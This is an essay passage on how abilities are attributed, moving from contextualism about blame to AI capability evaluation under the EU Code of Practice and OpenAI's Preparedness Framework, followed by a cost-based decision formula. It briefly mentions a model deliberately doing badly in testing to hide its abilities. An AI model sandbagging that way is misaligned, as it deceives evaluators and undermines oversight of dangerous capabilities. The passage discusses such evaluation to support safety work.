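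If blame does depend on ability, contextualism might seem to imply that whether someone deserves blame depends on who is discussing her. *Non Relativist Contextualism about Free Will* (2010) finds it similarly implausible that the same action could be free in one context and unfree in another. A comparison from Vetter helps to avoid such results. Suppose geneticists define "gene X" as the part of the genome typically responsible for being tall. "Tall" means different things when we talk about toddlers and basketball players, but gene X is still the same gene. Likewise, we might use a word whose meaning shifts with context, such as "can", to identify the kind of control that responsibility requires, and that control would stay the same across contexts.

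### Abilities that a model hasn't shown in use

Safety rules for AI count abilities that a model hasn't shown in ordinary use, because somebody may bring them out later. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign the Code to test their most advanced models with state-of-the-art elicitation, to reduce the risk of missing something a model can do, and to guard against a model deliberately doing badly. The Code's examples of suitable methods include better prompts, tools, more computation and fine-tuning.

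The Code requires companies to at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse a model, and to test it with the kind of software and tools it is likely to have in use. They don't have to find everything that anyone could ever get it to do. If a criminal gang could spend a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a model to write effective malware, it would hardly matter to the victims whether the fine-tuning had revealed the ability or created it. The gang couldn't do this if it took the resources of a large AI company. The Code also asks for a safety margin, partly in case the testers failed to elicit some abilities or the model improves after testing.

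OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. In its 2025 version, a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI launched under the safeguards for High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

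GPT-6 Astra went through a similar stage at the next level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). After restricting this work, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

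The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, so ordinary customers can't use it for advanced hacking. But OpenAI has to classify the model by what it can do without these restrictions. If refusals counted as a lack of ability, a company could treat the effect of its safeguards as evidence that the model didn't need them.

A company could say that it "cannot rule out" almost any ability in almost any model, because it is so hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. The phrase is informative only if there is some reason to suspect the ability, such as strong results on related tasks, and the company explains what evidence would remove that suspicion.

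A school buying an AI tutor should count abilities differently. It needs good lessons from teachers' ordinary instructions, so the tutor's best score across 50 expert prompts is of little use to it. Harding and Sharadin point out that a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, if a company will use a model mostly to judge whether reviews of romantic comedies are favourable, the test should include plenty of those reviews. The school should likewise test the tutor on its own pupils' work and count every refusal as a failure.

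A model that succeeded once in a hundred tries would be useless to the school, but it might be good enough for a criminal who could automatically check which attacks worked.

### Which mistake is worse

We can explain much of this variation by comparing the cost of two mistakes: treating someone as able when they aren't, and treating them as unable when they are. Let p be the probability that a person or model has the ability, C the cost of wrongly crediting it and D the cost of wrongly denying it. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is better to act as though the ability is there when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

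p > C / (C + D)

Here are three decisions with invented costs:

| Decision | Cost of wrongly crediting (C) | Cost of wrongly denying (D) | Act as though the ability is there if p is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding safeguards against hacking | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Attributing income to a parent | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Buying an AI tutor | 4 | 1 | 80% |

If an AI company wrongly credits a model with dangerous hacking skills, it delays a product and inconveniences honest security researchers. If it wrongly decides the model lacks them, criminals might use it to shut down a hospital. A court that overestimates what a parent could earn may leave her with debts she can't pay, while one that underestimates it deprives a child of support. Neither of the court's mistakes is obviously worse, which fits the usual civil standard that a claim should be more likely true than not. If the school wrongly rejects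 the tutor, it can keep its present arrangements, but if it wrongly buys the tutor, its pupils could lose a term's maths. It is usually worse to blame someone for not doing what she couldn't do than to let someone off, so we should want strong evidence of ability before we blame anyone.

Two parties can therefore act differently on the same evidence without contradicting each other. If there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain ability, a company might add safeguards against its misuse while a customer refuses to pay for it. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, which didn't commit it to believing that the model had reached the threshold.

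The costs don't fully explain why the school and the criminal behave differently. They would still do so if both knew for certain that a model succeeded once in a hundred tries, because they need different abilities from it. It also matters whose costs we include. Suppose a benefits office deciding whether claimants can work considers only its own budget. Wrongly crediting someone with the ability costs the office nothing, so C is zero, and under the formula the office should treat everyone as able to work if there is any chance that they are. To get a fair answer, the office has to include what the mistake would cost the claimant.
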